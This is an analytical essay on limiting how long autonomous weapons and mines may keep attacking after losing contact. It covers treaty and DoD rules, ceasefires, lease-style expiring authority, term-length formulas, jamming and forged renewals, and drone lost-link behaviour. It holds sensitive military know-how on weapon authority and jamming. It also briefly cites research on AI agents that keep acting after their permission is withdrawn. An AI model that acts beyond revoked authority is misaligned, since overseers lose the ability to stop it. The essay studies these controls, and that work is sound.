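### Guards instead of a timer

Anti-personnel mines that soldiers lay by hand must meet the same limits unless the army keeps them in a marked, fenced area that troops watch, and clears them before leaving. Mines that throw fragments in only one direction are also exempt for up to 72 hours, even without a fence, if they are right beside the unit that placed them and soldiers keep civilians out.

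In effect, an army can choose between a mine that stops by itself and one that soldiers guard. But if the enemy drives the army out, Article 5 releases it from the duty to guard or clear the area for as long as it cannot do so. This is probably unavoidable, but it leaves mines without timers where the people who laid them can no longer reach them. The enemy force that takes the area must then protect civilians from the mines as far as it can.

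The rules are looser for anti-vehicle mines. Remotely delivered mines need a self-destruct or self-neutralization mechanism and a back-up only "to the extent feasible", and the annex gives no failure rates for them. Hand-laid mines do not have to stop by themselves.

The requirement for remotely delivered anti-vehicle mines comes close to describing an outdated order. A back-up feature should ensure that the mine stops working when it "no longer serves the military purpose" for which the army placed it. But a mine cannot detect when that happens, so whoever chooses the battery or sets the timer has to guess.

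Most countries have banned anti-personnel mines under a separate 1997 treaty, so the 30-day and 120-day limits matter mainly to countries that haven't joined it.

### The American directive on autonomous weapons

A mine stays in one place, but an autonomous weapon may travel and search for targets, so it needs a limit on area as well as time. The January 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, the US Department of Defense's policy on such weapons, calls for training, doctrine and procedures that give "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will complete its attacks within a timeframe and area consistent with its commander's and operator's intentions (DoD, 2023). If the weapon cannot do so, it must end the attack or get further input from the operator before continuing.

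This is close to giving a weapon authority that expires unless an operator renews it. A weapon that has lost its link cannot get the operator's input, so it has to stop if it cannot finish within its limits. But the clause sets no maximum time or area, so a commander can allow a weapon to hunt for a week.

According to Paul Scharre (2023) of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research organization, the limit on area is new, since the original version limited only time. He also notes that the department used to require measures that would "ensure" these results, and he calls "sufficient confidence" a softer requirement. The softer requirement may also be more realistic, because no number of successful tests can prove that a weapon will never fail.

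The wording may change, because a presidential memorandum requires the Pentagon to review and update the directive within 90 days, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*.

### What the ICRC and the UN experts proposed

Since 2021, the ICRC has sought limits on time, area and scale, but it has not proposed a number of hours or kilometres. A single figure would be hard to choose, because a gun that shoots down incoming missiles may need to act alone for only seconds, while an underwater vehicle may need to do so for weeks. But without figures, an inspector has much less to check than under the mine rules.

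In August 2026 the ICRC (2026) repeated its call for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, and asked for a rule limiting other autonomous weapons to targets that are military objectives "by nature". The rule would allow attacks on tanks but not on a school that is a military objective only because soldiers are using it. This would reduce the danger of a weapon acting on outdated information, since the soldiers may leave the school after launch, while a tank would still be a military objective.

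The countries that belong to the CCW discussed similar limits in a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS). The draft of 18 December 2025, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), lists measures that states "should" take to keep these weapons under human judgement and control. They would affect a cut-off weapon in different ways:

| Measure in the draft | Effect once the weapon has lost contact |
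|---|---|
| Limits on duration, area and number of attacks | Still work if someone has built them into the weapon |
| Timely deactivation | Fails if it needs a radio link |
| Self-destruction, self-deactivation or self-neutralization | Still works, at whatever time or event someone has set |
| No significant change to the mission without a human | Keeps the weapon from taking on new tasks, but also from dropping an outdated one |
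| A defined perimeter | Limits where the weapon attacks but not for how long |

The draft joins timely deactivation and the self-stopping devices with "and/or", so a weapon that people can switch off by radio would satisfy that measure without a timer. Jamming could then leave the weapon with no way to stop. Replacing "and/or" with "and" would require both, but the weapon could then stop during a mission that is still needed, which is the usual weakness of expiring authority.

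A draft of the group's final report still contained most of these measures when the experts met for the last time. It included restrictions on time, space and the number of attacks, and the ability to deactivate or neutralize the weapon, according to Human Rights Watch's 1 September statement, *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026). The group adopted the report three days later, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026).

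The chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, said the adopted text specified how people should exercise control and judgement. Austria complained that the text had lost important paragraphs and that a few delegations had made fundamental changes at the last minute. Both statements are in the transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*. The December draft is therefore a better guide to what the group discussed than to the exact words it adopted.

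Countries also disagreed about what the report required of them. Before its adoption, Turkey said that the text created no new legal obligations and did not demand constant direct human control, according to a United Nations transcript. It also did not want the work to be a step towards a binding treaty. On Turkey's reading, a state that sends out a weapon for several days without contact need only follow the law that already binds it.

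Russia said at the later meeting that existing law applies in full and that each state should choose its own methods of control. It added that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm of war. Austria warned that differing national approaches could undermine the law. Austria's argument seems stronger for ceasefires than for attacks in general, because the safety of an army that stops fighting depends on how long the other side's weapons stay active. If each country sets its own secret time limit, neither army can know when it is safe.

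### What governments agreed in Geneva

The decision then passed to a conference of the CCW's members in Geneva. Before the conference, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a set of rules. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) had called the experts' report a sufficient basis for negotiations, even though it did not reflect all the group's progress. The ICRC wanted governments to negotiate a binding treaty in 2027.

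On 21 November 2026 the conference instead agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The CCW decides by consensus, so any of its 128 member countries could have blocked a stronger decision. Activists accused Russia and the United States of doing so. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's high representative for disarmament, called the outcome a significant achievement but acknowledged that people could view it positively or negatively.

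Countries have two years to suggest rules, which could be legally binding or optional, according to NPR's *Killer robots* (2026). Governments did not commit to a maximum operating time or to requiring weapons to stop by themselves if they lose contact. Until they do, each country can decide how long its weapons run, subject to the general law on who is responsible for a late attack.

### Do any of these rules mention ceasefires?

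The 1907 convention requires each country to do its utmost to remove its mines at "the close of the war", and to tell its former enemy where it has moored mines off the enemy's coast. A ceasefire does not close a war, so the mines could stay in place during an armistice that lasts for years.

Amended Protocol II comes closer. Articles 9 and 10 impose duties "without delay after the cessation of active hostilities", which could include a lasting ceasefire, though perhaps not a two-week one like Iran's in April 2026. Each side must then clear its minefields or keep them fenced and guarded, and use its records to protect civilians. It must also give the other side its records of mines in areas it no longer controls. But if either side's forces are in the other's territory, as they are when many ceasefires begin, both may withhold this information for as long as their security requires. The articles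 also place these duties on people and do not require the mines themselves to stop.

The UN draft of December 2025 does not mention ceasefires. Its measures are meant mainly to keep attacks within humanitarian law, so a weapon could destroy an enemy radar during a ceasefire without breaching the draft, as long as it stayed within its time limit and perimeter. The target limits the ICRC asked for in August would not prevent this either.

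The American clause does not mention ceasefires either, but one could read it as covering them, because it requires a weapon to complete its attacks "consistent with commander and operator intentions". Once a ceasefire begins, the commander presumably no longer intends any attack. But a weapon that has lost its link can follow only the limits entered before launch, which reflect what the commander wanted before the ceasefire.

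## How long should authority last without renewal?

Whoever launches an autonomous weapon has to decide how long it may keep attacking if nobody can reach it. Waddell and Onoda had open-ended authority, which lasts until a recall arrives. Authority can instead be set to lapse when renewals stop arriving, but then it lapses even if the mission is still needed.

The right term depends on the weapon, but as a rough guide, a term about four times as long as the average outage prevents nearly all the needless stops that ordinary radio trouble would cause. The commander can still send a recall before the term ends, which will stop any units that receive it.

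### The two generals problem

Suppose a headquarters recalls a patrol by radio and the patrol replies that it is stopping. If the reply arrives, headquarters knows that the patrol got the recall, but the patrol doesn't know whether its reply arrived. Headquarters can confirm the reply, but then it won't know whether the patrol heard the confirmation.

Computer scientists call this the two generals problem. *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990) describes two divisions of an army camped on separate hills, with the enemy in the valley below. They will win if they attack together, but a division that attacks alone will lose. The generals can communicate only through a messenger, who may get lost or be captured. Even though he gets through every time, the generals can't agree to attack, because neither can ever be certain that the other will.

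If no message arrives, the second general doesn't know about the plan, so zero messages are not enough. Now suppose that *k* messages are not enough but *k* + 1 are. Whoever sends the last message attacks without knowing whether it arrived. Since the generals only attack together, the other general must attack even if the message didn't arrive. The last message was therefore unnecessary and *k* messages were enough, which contradicts the assumption. So no number of messages is enough.

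The same proof applies to two commanders who will each stop fighting only if certain that the other will too. It is a smaller obstacle in practice, because real commanders accept some risk, and repeating a message can make that risk very small. A patrol can also obey a recall without knowing what headquarters knows. The problem is more serious when headquarters has to assure the enemy that a patrol has stopped fighting. If no reply comes, headquarters can't tell whether the patrol missed the recall or the reply got lost. Dönitz had this problem with his submarines in May 1945.

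Setting a time limit in advance avoids much of this. Halpern and Moses point out that people can share knowledge by belonging to the same community, as licensed drivers all know what a red light means. Computers can likewise share information loaded before they join the network. If a commander and a unit agree on an end time before the unit leaves, both know it without any further messages. Renewals bring back some uncertainty because the commander may not know whether the last one arrived, but he still knows the latest time the unit's authority can end.

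### Leases between computers

Permission that ends by itself is an established idea in computing. Gray and Cheriton (1989), in *Leases*, proposed the lease, which gives its holder specified rights for a limited time. They designed it for computers that keep their own copies of files from a central server. A copy becomes outdated when someone changes the original, much as an order does when the situation changes.

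In their example, a workstation gets a ten-second lease on a program file. For those ten seconds, it can use its own copy without checking with the server, because the server won't allow changes to the file without the workstation's approval. If someone wants to install a new version, the server requests approval from every leaseholder. If it can't reach one of them, it waits until that lease runs out and then makes the change, without needing a reply from the missing computer.

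Gray and Cheriton describe older systems as leases with extreme terms. With a term of zero, a computer must check with the server every time it uses its copy of the data, which overloaded the server in an early version of the Andrew file system. The later version used an effectively infinite term and relied on the server to notify computers of changes. If the connection failed, a computer could go on using outdated data, though a check every ten minutes limited how long this lasted. Onoda's authority to fight likewise had an infinite term, while a soldier who must ask permission for every shot has a term of zero.

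In their model, a short lease gave most of the benefit of a long one. A ten-second term cut checking traffic to a tenth of what a zero term required, and total server traffic was only 4.5% higher than with an infinite term. These figures come from the recorded file use of a single computer, so the ten-second term doesn't apply to weapons. But calculations for radio outages show a similar pattern, with the first few hours of a term providing most of the benefit.

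Some of their rules for running leases would also suit a military headquarters:

- The server grants no new leases on a file while a change to it is waiting. A commander should likewise send no renewal that runs past an agreed ceasefire.
- After a crash, the server needs to remember only the longest term it granted, and wait that long. A new headquarters that had lost its predecessor's records could do the same.
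- For files that many computers share, the server can broadcast one renewal to all of them, and withdraw a file by leaving it out of the next broadcast. A commander could stop a unit this way without contacting it.

The rules for website certificates offer more recent evidence. A certificate is a file that proves a website's identity to a visitor's browser, and its issuer can revoke it before it expires. In April 2025 the certificate issuers and browser makers who set the rules voted 29 to 0, with five abstentions, to cut the maximum life of a certificate from 398 days to 47 by March 2029. CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025) calls relying on revocation alone "untenable". Issuers don't always revoke certificates on time, and browsers can't always check whether they have, but browsers enforce expiry dates very reliably.

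The comparison with weapons is limited because a weapon has to enforce its own time limit, and a faulty one might not. A website can't ignore its certificate's expiry date, because the browser checks it. Expiry can also do more harm with a weapon. A website with an expired certificate loses some visitors, but a weapon whose authority has expired might leave soldiers undefended.

### Bombers that turned back

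The United States used a form of expiring authority for its nuclear bombers. In 1958 the Air Force feared that a surprise attack would destroy them on the ground, and wanted to launch them on a warning even though it might be false. The U.S. Air Force's *Memorandum From Chief of Staff, USAF, to the JCS* describes a procedure in which crews flew to a set point on their route and turned home there unless they had received the word "go". In tests the word reached 95% of the aircraft.

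The procedure changed what happened when the radio failed. Suppose 100 bombers take off and a message reaches 95 of them. If crews need a "go" word to continue, the other five turn back from a real war. If crews continue unless recalled, those five bomb the Soviet Union over a false alarm. The Air Force preferred the first error, and most people would agree. The choice is harder with conventional weapons, because a needless stop and a needless attack may do similar harm.

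According to Time's *The Safety Catch On the Deterrent*, the Air Force could also recall the bombers until the moment they dropped their bombs, though headquarters expected to do so long before they reached the turning point. Having both safeguards mattered because the "go" word did not expire. A crew that received it and then lost its radio kept its authority to attack for the rest of the flight.

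A unit can receive renewals without replying. In late 1958 the Air Force kept armed B-52s in the air continuously for three months in a trial called Head Start. The National Security Archive, a research organization, describes frequent radio messages that the crews did not have to answer. This would be useful for a drone or submarine that has to stay hidden, since it could listen for renewals without giving away its position by transmitting.

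The Air Force also warned in its memo that nobody could turn back a missile launched on a false alarm. Renewals don't help with a weapon that can't receive or act on them after launch, so authority to fire an ordinary ballistic missile has to expire at the launcher.

### Choosing the term

Let *L* be the term of the authority, and let *e* be the largest relative clock error, so that an hour on the unit's clock takes at most 1 + *e* real hours. A unit that loses contact just after a renewal will go on for at most:

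*L*(1 + *e*)

With a two-hour term and a clock error of 1%, the limit is 2 hours, 1 minute and 12 seconds. An error of one part in 10,000 adds less than a second. Only a slow clock on the unit is dangerous, since a fast one makes the unit stop early.

The formula starts the term when the renewal arrives, so if a message takes ten minutes to get through, the authority ends ten minutes later than the sender might expect. Gray and Cheriton deal with this by subtracting the delivery time and an allowance for clock error from the holder's term. A commander could get much the same result by stating the time a renewal ends instead of how long it lasts.

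If a ceasefire starts immediately, the overrun can be as long as *L*(1 + *e*). If the two governments agree on Monday to stop at noon on Wednesday, the overrun can be almost zero, because every renewal sent after the agreement can expire by then. A unit that loses contact on Tuesday stops early, and no unit continues past noon by more than its clock error.

A term might have stopped the German submarine U-530, which lost radio reception at the end of April 1945 and began attacking convoys on about 4 May. A 72-hour term would have run out the day before. But the same term would also have stopped submarines that were out of contact earlier in the war, when Germany still wanted them to fight.

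To find out how often this would happen, a commander needs to know how long outages last. The simplest assumption is that an outage is equally likely to end in any given minute, however long it has already lasted. Outages then follow an exponential distribution. If the average outage lasts 1/*m*, the probability that an outage lasts longer than *L* is:

P(outage longer than *L*) = exp(−*mL*)

For outages that last 30 minutes on average, *m* is 2 per hour:

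| Term, *L* | *mL* | Outages that outlast the term |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 1 | 37% |
| 1 hour | 2 | 14% |
| 2 hours | 4 | 1.8% |
| 3 hours | 6 | 0.25% |
| 4 hours | 8 | 0.03% |

Each of these lapses is needless if the mission is still needed. Extending the term from 30 minutes to two hours prevents about 35 lapses in every 100 outages, while extending it from two hours to four prevents fewer than two more. The table assumes that a renewal arrived just before the link failed. If renewals come every 15 minutes, the unit may have only 1 hour 45 minutes left of a two-hour term, and the share of outages that cause a lapse rises from 1.8% to 3%.

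A commander can also start from the proportion of lapses he will accept, *p*, and work out the term:

*L* = (1/*m*) × ln(1/*p*)

A term of 2 hours 18 minutes keeps needless lapses to 1%, and a term of 3 hours 27 minutes keeps them to 0.1%. Each tenfold reduction adds 69 minutes to the term, and so to the longest possible overrun.

The best balance depends on how likely peace is. Suppose a needless lapse costs *a*, and each hour of possible overrun costs *b*, which takes into account both the chance of a ceasefire and the damage a late attack would do. The commander wants to make *a* × exp(−*mL*) + *bL* as small as possible. Provided that *am* is greater than *b*, the best term is:

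*L* = (1/*m*) × ln(*am*/*b*)

Nobody can measure *a* or *b* precisely. But if peace talks make a ceasefire ten times as likely, *b* rises tenfold and the best term falls by 69 minutes, whatever it was before. So commanders should shorten terms when talks begin, though they don't need to cut them to a tenth of their previous length.

### Sending the recall three ways

A commander might hope to avoid needless lapses by keeping open-ended authority and sending the recall over several channels. Suppose he uses three, and each fails 20% of the time. If the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail is:

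0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008

With three channels that fail independently, the recall misses 8 units out of 1,000. But if one jammer or destroyed relay station knocks out all three, the recall misses 200, as many as it would with a single channel.

Channel failures will usually be partly shared and partly independent. Suppose something blocks all three channels for 10% of 1,000 units, and each channel fails independently about 11% of the time for the rest, so each has an overall failure rate of 20%. The recall then misses about 101 units. A fourth channel with the same weakness would reduce this only to about 100, so adding a channel does almost nothing unless it avoids whatever blocks the others.

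With open-ended authority, the 101 units that don't get the recall keep fighting until someone reaches them. Adding a two-hour term stops those units within about two hours, while the other 899 still stop when they get the recall.

### Limiting attacks as well as hours

A time limit does less to contain a fast machine than a slow one. *The Bureaucracy of Speed* (Parakhin, 2026) makes this point about AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own and may keep acting after their permission is withdrawn. The most harm an agent can do before its permission expires, counted in operations, is its speed multiplied by the length of the permission. In a simulation, an agent that carried out 100 operations per time step under a 60-step permission completed 6,000 unauthorized operations. A cancellation that took five steps to arrive still allowed 500. When each permission covered only 50 operations,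 the agent completed 50, and a faster agent could not have done more.

An autonomous weapon that can attack ten targets an hour could attack 20 in a two-hour term of authority. If each renewal also allowed at most three attacks, the weapon could make only three before it needed another renewal. Unlike a time limit, a limit on attacks does not depend on the weapon's clock.

A weapon limited to a set number of attacks still needs a limit on how long it stays active. A sea mine can explode only once, but without a timer it may do so decades after the war. A weapon with both limits stops when it reaches either one.

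Parakhin also warns against waiting for every agent to confirm a cancellation, because one that is offline can hold up the process. A government would have the same problem if it waited for every drone to reply before declaring its forces stopped. If the drones' authority expired, the government could declare them stopped once the longest term had run out, as long as it trusted the timers.

### Could jamming shelter the enemy?

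An enemy who knows that a weapon's authority will lapse without renewal has a reason to jam the renewal signals. This is the most serious objection to expiring authority, and the exponential formula understates the risk, because a deliberate outage lasts as long as the enemy can keep it going.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 95% of outages are ordinary and last 30 minutes on average, while the other 5% are caused by jamming and last all day. With a two-hour term, authority lapses in 6.7% of outages. A four-hour term lowers that only to 5%, because the extra two hours prevent almost all the ordinary lapses but none of those from jamming. To outlast the jamming, the term would have to be longer than a day, and the weapon could then go on attacking for a day after a ceasefire.

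Burak Oktenli, an independent researcher, takes up this objection in an August 2026 article for the Modern War Institute. He mainly proposes that a weapon should lose permission to attack as soon as the evidence supporting it gets worse, and regain it only when the improvement lasts. His example is a loitering munition, a drone that circles while it waits for a target. It loses its link, its satellite navigation and a clear view, and correctly gives up its permission to attack. Then it gets one good position update or a few seconds of a steady target. If its software restores permission as readily as it removes it, the munition can regain full permission immediately, even though the evidence is still poor.

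Oktenli wants lasting evidence, independent confirmation, new input from an operator, or some combination before a weapon regains permission. The new permission should depend on the evidence behind it and end if the target track or navigation data changes before the attack. He sets no standard waiting time, because a system defending against a mass attack needs a different rule from a drone operating near civilians. He wants testers to record what a weapon is allowed to do at each moment of a simulated electronic attack, as well as whether the attack fools its sensors.

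On jamming, he replies that an enemy will attack a weapon's sensors and communications anyway. Letting a weapon keep full authority when its evidence is poor does not defeat the jamming, and in his words "simply converts uncertainty into permission". He proposes deciding before the mission what the weapon may still do in that case. It could lose permission to attack but keep navigating, watching a target, relaying data or returning to a set area. It would be ready to attack again once its permission came back.

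This makes a lapse less harmful, but the enemy can still protect itself by jamming. If a radar crew can block a drone's renewal signal so that the drone may only watch, the crew is safe from that drone for as long as the jamming lasts. The attacker could send other weapons, including crewed ones, or try to find the jammer, which is easier when it transmits continuously. If neither is possible, the attacker has to choose between giving the drone a longer term of authority and accepting a less useful weapon.

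Oktenli also focuses mainly on whether the weapon has identified its target correctly, not on whether the war is still on. He would let some weapons keep attacking certain targets without a communications link if several of their own sensors agreed. Those sensors might correctly identify a tank an hour into a ceasefire. To cover ceasefires, his rule would have to include a recent renewal of authority in the evidence required for every attack.

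A rule that responds to worsening evidence can also miss a slow decline. *Trust Responsive Runtime Authorization for Agentic AI* (2026) tested such a rule for AI agents in a simulation. The rule cut permissions promptly when conditions worsened suddenly, but the cut never triggered when the same decline was gradual. The agent then kept too much authority for most of the decline, and for longer than under a rule that treated loss and recovery alike. A fixed term doesn't have this weakness, because it ends whether or not anything has detected a problem.

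### Forged recalls and forged renewals

A forged recall could disarm a force in the middle of a battle. Strict authentication is the obvious defence, but Onoda's case shows that a test can be so strict that almost no genuine order could pass it. Strict checks are much safer when authority expires. If headquarters recalls 1,000 units and the check rejects 5% of genuine recalls, 50 units will keep fighting. They will do so indefinitely if their authority is open-ended, but with a two-hour term they will stop within about two hours, provided that headquarters has also stopped sending renewals.

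A forged renewal could keep a weapon fighting after its own side had stopped. An enemy might forge one to make the other side look as if it had broken the ceasefire, though he would seldom want to prolong attacks on himself. An outside group that wanted the war to continue might do the same. The bomber procedure guarded against false orders to continue. Crews needed no message to turn back, but according to Time, those who got the order to go on had to check it with their base, compare the message and the frequency, and then receive another confirmation.

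Frequent renewals mostly prevent strict checks from causing needless lapses. If renewals come every 15 minutes, a unit with a two-hour term has about eight chances to accept one. If each has an independent 5% chance of being wrongly rejected, the chance that all eight are rejected is less than one in ten billion. The main danger is again a shared cause, since a unit that left with the wrong codes would reject every renewal.

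Two further precautions would limit the damage from a successful forgery. Each renewal should state when it was issued, so nobody can record an old one and use it again. The weapon should also have a final time limit that no message can extend. If that limit is 48 hours after launch, even perfectly forged renewals can't keep the weapon attacking on the third day.

The final limit also protects against an officer who opposes the ceasefire and has the genuine codes. His renewals would pass authentication because the weapon cannot detect that he is defying his government. Requiring approval from two separate offices would make it harder for him to renew the weapon's authority, but the enemy could then block legitimate renewals by disrupting either office.

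### What if headquarters is destroyed?

Authority that expires could also make a country's leaders a more tempting target. If Iran's units had needed Tehran to renew their authority every two hours, the attack that killed Ali Khamenei on 28 February 2026 might have stopped them from retaliating. Iran designed its mosaic defence so that units could still retaliate after such an attack.

Iran could allow several headquarters to send renewals, so that the force keeps fighting if any of them survives. If each of three headquarters had an independent 20% chance of being destroyed, the chance of losing all three would be 0.8%. But a ceasefire would depend on every surviving headquarters agreeing to stop sending renewals, because any one of them could keep the weapons active until their final time limit. The government could reduce this risk by letting the reserve headquarters renew only the authority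 to defend Iranian territory, and keeping for itself the power to renew authority for attacks abroad.

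## What do drones do today when they lose contact?

Most drones have a rule for what to do when they lose contact with their operator. The rule usually covers where the aircraft flies next, but not whether it may still attack. A survey or reconnaissance drone typically waits a few seconds and then flies home, while some of the attack drones that Russia sends against Ukraine keep searching for a target until they run out of fuel. Both would respond the same way if the war had ended.

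Machines don't feel pride or fear of trial, two of the reasons soldiers kept fighting after their wars ended. But they also can't infer that a war is over from signs they weren't built to recognize.

### The usual responses to a lost link

Manufacturers program drones' responses to a lost link mainly for safety. According to George Mason University's *UAS Loss of Link Procedure Evaluation Methodology*, an uncrewed aircraft follows its programmed procedure until the link returns or the flight ends safely. Air traffic controllers need to predict where an aircraft that has lost its link will go, which is hard because manufacturers and operators use different procedures.

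PX4's *Safety (Failsafe) Configuration* and ArduPilot's *GCS Failsafe*, the manuals for two open-source autopilot programs, cover most of the options between them:

| Response | What the aircraft does | Likely reason for choosing it |
|---|---|---|
| Return | Flies back to its launch point | Saves the aircraft, and the link may recover on the way |
| Hold | Hovers or circles where it is | Gives the link time to recover |
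| Land | Comes down where it is | Avoids flying on without a reliable position |
| Continue | Flies the rest of its planned mission | A short break in contact doesn't waste the flight |
| End the flight | Stops its motors or shuts off its controls, perhaps releasing a parachute | Keeps it from straying somewhere dangerous |

Someone also has to choose how long contact must be lost before the aircraft reacts. ArduPilot's default is five seconds. DeltaQuad's aircraft fly home after 60 seconds by default, according to its *Data Link Loss Failsafe Trigger*. In a test of how air traffic controllers cope with lost contact, Fern and colleagues copied an existing American procedure in which the aircraft waits one minute and then goes back the way it came.

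A short time limit on lost contact can ruin a mission when the link is merely unreliable. In October 2026 some Ukrainian drones lost their satellite link for 10 to 20 seconds at a time when they flew at about 110–120 km/h, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Cancels Drone Missions as Starlink Restrictions Disrupt Battlefield Communications*. They kept flying during these gaps, covering up to about 670 metres in each. A five-second limit would have turned them back every time, while a 60-second limit would have let them continue. A drone running ArduPilot also keeps flying home after the link recovers, until the pilot changes its flight mode. Oktenli wants similar caution before a weapon regains permission to attack.

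To fly home, the aircraft must also know where it is. If jamming blocks satellite navigation as well as the operator's signals, PX4 may have to land the aircraft on the spot, or bring it down if it has no position at all. The US Army's Shadow reconnaissance drone had a "Lost-Link Holding and Ditch Point", according to a procedure published by EFF, a digital rights group. The name suggests that the planners expected to lose some aircraft there. Mark's *What Happens When a Drone Loses Its Way?* reports that one Shadow did not come home as programmed.

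PX4 has one setting that resembles expiring authority. An operator can set a maximum flight time, after which the aircraft returns home whether or not the link is working. The setting is off by default and is meant for places where regulations limit the length of a mission. It does not restrict the aircraft's authority to attack.

Most of these responses work poorly for a one-way attack drone. If it flies home, it brings live explosives back to its own crew, and if it lands near the enemy, the enemy may capture it intact. Crashing is safer but wastes the drone. Continuing the attack often looks like the best choice to the side that launched it.

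### Why jamming favours weapons that need no link

The enemy can exploit a drone that always reacts to jamming in the same way. In *Electronic warfare in Ukraine, explained* (Laichter and Moroziuk, 2026), a Ukrainian officer with the call sign "Secret" describes how his unit does this with certain Russian drones. When the unit jams them, they turn back towards the last place where they had a stable signal. The unit then stops jamming, the drones come forward again, and the soldiers repeat this until the fuel runs out. This doesn't work on a drone that flies on despite the jamming.

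Armies can also protect the link between drone and operator. In his Modern War Institute article, Corbett describes drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which jamming can't easily affect. The operator can call off such a drone as long as the cable holds. Careful radio discipline can work too. According to *The Autonomous Battlefield* (2026), an essay by the retired American general David Petraeus and Flanagan, reposted by QOSHE, a Ukrainian brigade attacked near Kharkiv in December 2024 with remotely controlled machines and lost none of them to jamming.

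Petraeus and Flanagan write that Ukrainian operators now routinely launch drones expecting to lose the link within minutes. When that happens, a growing number of drones on both sides of the war switch to their onboard programming and continue until the operator regains control or the mission is complete. As of March 2026, drones that could find and attack targets without continuous control numbered in the thousands, compared with millions of remotely controlled ones.

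Russia has since used such weapons in cities. On 6 July 2026 a small winged drone heading for a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia hit a wall, and the debris killed three civilians. Ukrainian investigators who examined the wreckage concluded that AI had chosen the final target, according to *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (Tu.no, 2026), a Norwegian report based on The New York Times. *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (Katola, 2026) reports that they found an Nvidia computing module and unencrypted object-recognition software. *How Russia Developed the First Killer AI Drone* (Dubow, 2026), an opinion piece, adds that the drone had no connection to its original operator.

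Some Russian drones that find, select and attack targets run on computer boards costing only about $100, according to Kryzhanivska (2026) in *Ukraine Drone Brief*. Murdoch (2026) reports in *Russia equips Geran attack drones with image-based navigation using Google map imagery* that Russia has also given its Geran attack drones stored pictures of the terrain to steer by. This makes them less dependent on satellite navigation, but it doesn't help a recall order reach them, because a drone can locate itself without being able to receive its operator's signals.

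On 2 December 2026 Russia attacked Kyiv with 29 jet-powered drones, killing nine people and injuring 47. Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to the Ukrainian president, said jamming over the city had blocked both satellite navigation and radio control, so the drones were attacking more or less at random with their onboard systems. He said a Shahed-type drone that loses remote guidance is usually programmed to search for a target until it runs out of fuel (The New Voice of Ukraine, *Jamming forces Russian drones to attack Kyiv chaotically*, 2026).

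The attack is weaker evidence about jamming than it first seemed. The next day, Beskrestnov said programming errors, not jamming, were causing drones to hit buildings as they descended, according to 24 Канал's *ЗСУ роблять усе, що можуть* (2026). Both statements could be true if jamming forced the drones to rely on their onboard systems, which then flew them into buildings, but he did not say this.

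A program like the one he described would be a serious problem at the start of a ceasefire. While the radio link works, a person guides the drone and can turn it away. Once jamming cuts the link, the drone becomes an autonomous weapon that finds its own targets, and its operator can no longer recall it.

### Corbett's commander's intent for machines

Corbett, an officer at the Army Cyber Institute at West Point, wants drones that do something more useful than fly home or follow a rigid route when jamming cuts them off. He would give the drone the part of the commander's intent that is easiest to turn into instructions, the key tasks. He works through an imaginary reconnaissance mission:

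1. Before launch, soldiers load a list of enemy systems in order of importance, and the areas where they expect to find them.
2. Jamming cuts the drone off, and it switches to its key tasks.
3. It flies to each area in turn. If satellite navigation fails too, it estimates its position from motion sensors and from a map it builds of its surroundings.
4. Its software compares each video frame with the kinds of object on the list.
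5. When it finds a match, it works out the target's map coordinates from its own estimated position.
6. It flies back towards the place where it lost the link, and then on towards its operator, until contact returns and it can send the coordinates.
7. The soldiers can now direct artillery at the target. They give the drone the same intent again or a new one.

No single military system could do all of this when Corbett wrote, though he thought each ability existed separately. Object recognition and navigation without satellites have since appeared in Russian attack drones, so the technical obstacles look smaller now.

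The sixth step would help in a ceasefire, although Corbett includes it for another reason. His drone has to regain contact before anyone can fire at what it found. If the war has ended in the meantime, the soldiers can ignore the coordinates and recall the drone. But this safeguard exists only because the drone is a scout. If its key task were to destroy the target, it would not need to regain contact before attacking. Corbett recognizes that a key task could include an attack, and leaves that case to existing policy, which in the United States is Directive 3000.09.

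Corbett explains how a drone carries on without its operator, but not how it could learn that its mission is void. Its key tasks stay the same however long the drone is out of contact, and he does not describe what it does if it searches every area and finds nothing to report. A simple addition would be to make the drone return to radio range at set times even if it has found nothing, so that its operator has regular chances to recall it.

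### Devitt's directives written in advance

In *Meaningful Human Command* (2023), the philosopher and cognitive scientist Devitt asks whether a commander can take responsibility now for what a machine will do later, when it is out of contact or acting too fast for anyone to follow. Her model is the advance care directive, in which patients record which treatments they would refuse, such as tube feeding or resuscitation, in case they become unable to decide.

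A commander would similarly sign an "advance control directive" before sending out an autonomous system. The directive would govern the system during a specified period when people can't intervene. Its contents would include:

- what the machine can do and where it is vulnerable
- the conditions it is fit to operate in
- the missions it may carry out, and their limits
- the commander's goals and the risks he accepts
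- who is responsible for which of its functions
- the records it must keep for later review

Most of the work comes before the signature. Commanders would simulate possible missions with lawyers, engineers and other experts. They would slow the simulation down for a cyber defence system that acts in milliseconds, and speed it up for an undersea vehicle that spends weeks doing almost nothing, so that people could follow and judge each decision. A commander given only part of the relevant information could not properly take responsibility, just as a patient's consent means little if the doctors have misled him.

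Devitt acknowledges plenty of evidence that advance care directives, the medical version, often fail to change the outcomes that matter, because decisions near the end of life are complicated and a patient's condition changes quickly. But she argues that machines are easier to restrict than patients, so it may be possible to plan acceptable behaviour for a limited set of functions. She also notes that the machine won't be able to change its decision or depart from what the commander authorized.

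That would help keep a weapon inside its limits, but it would be dangerous once the directive was outdated. The comparison with medicine also fails here, because a patient's directive guides doctors and relatives in the room, who can notice and argue if a new treatment has made it pointless, while a cut-off weapon has nobody beside it to do this.

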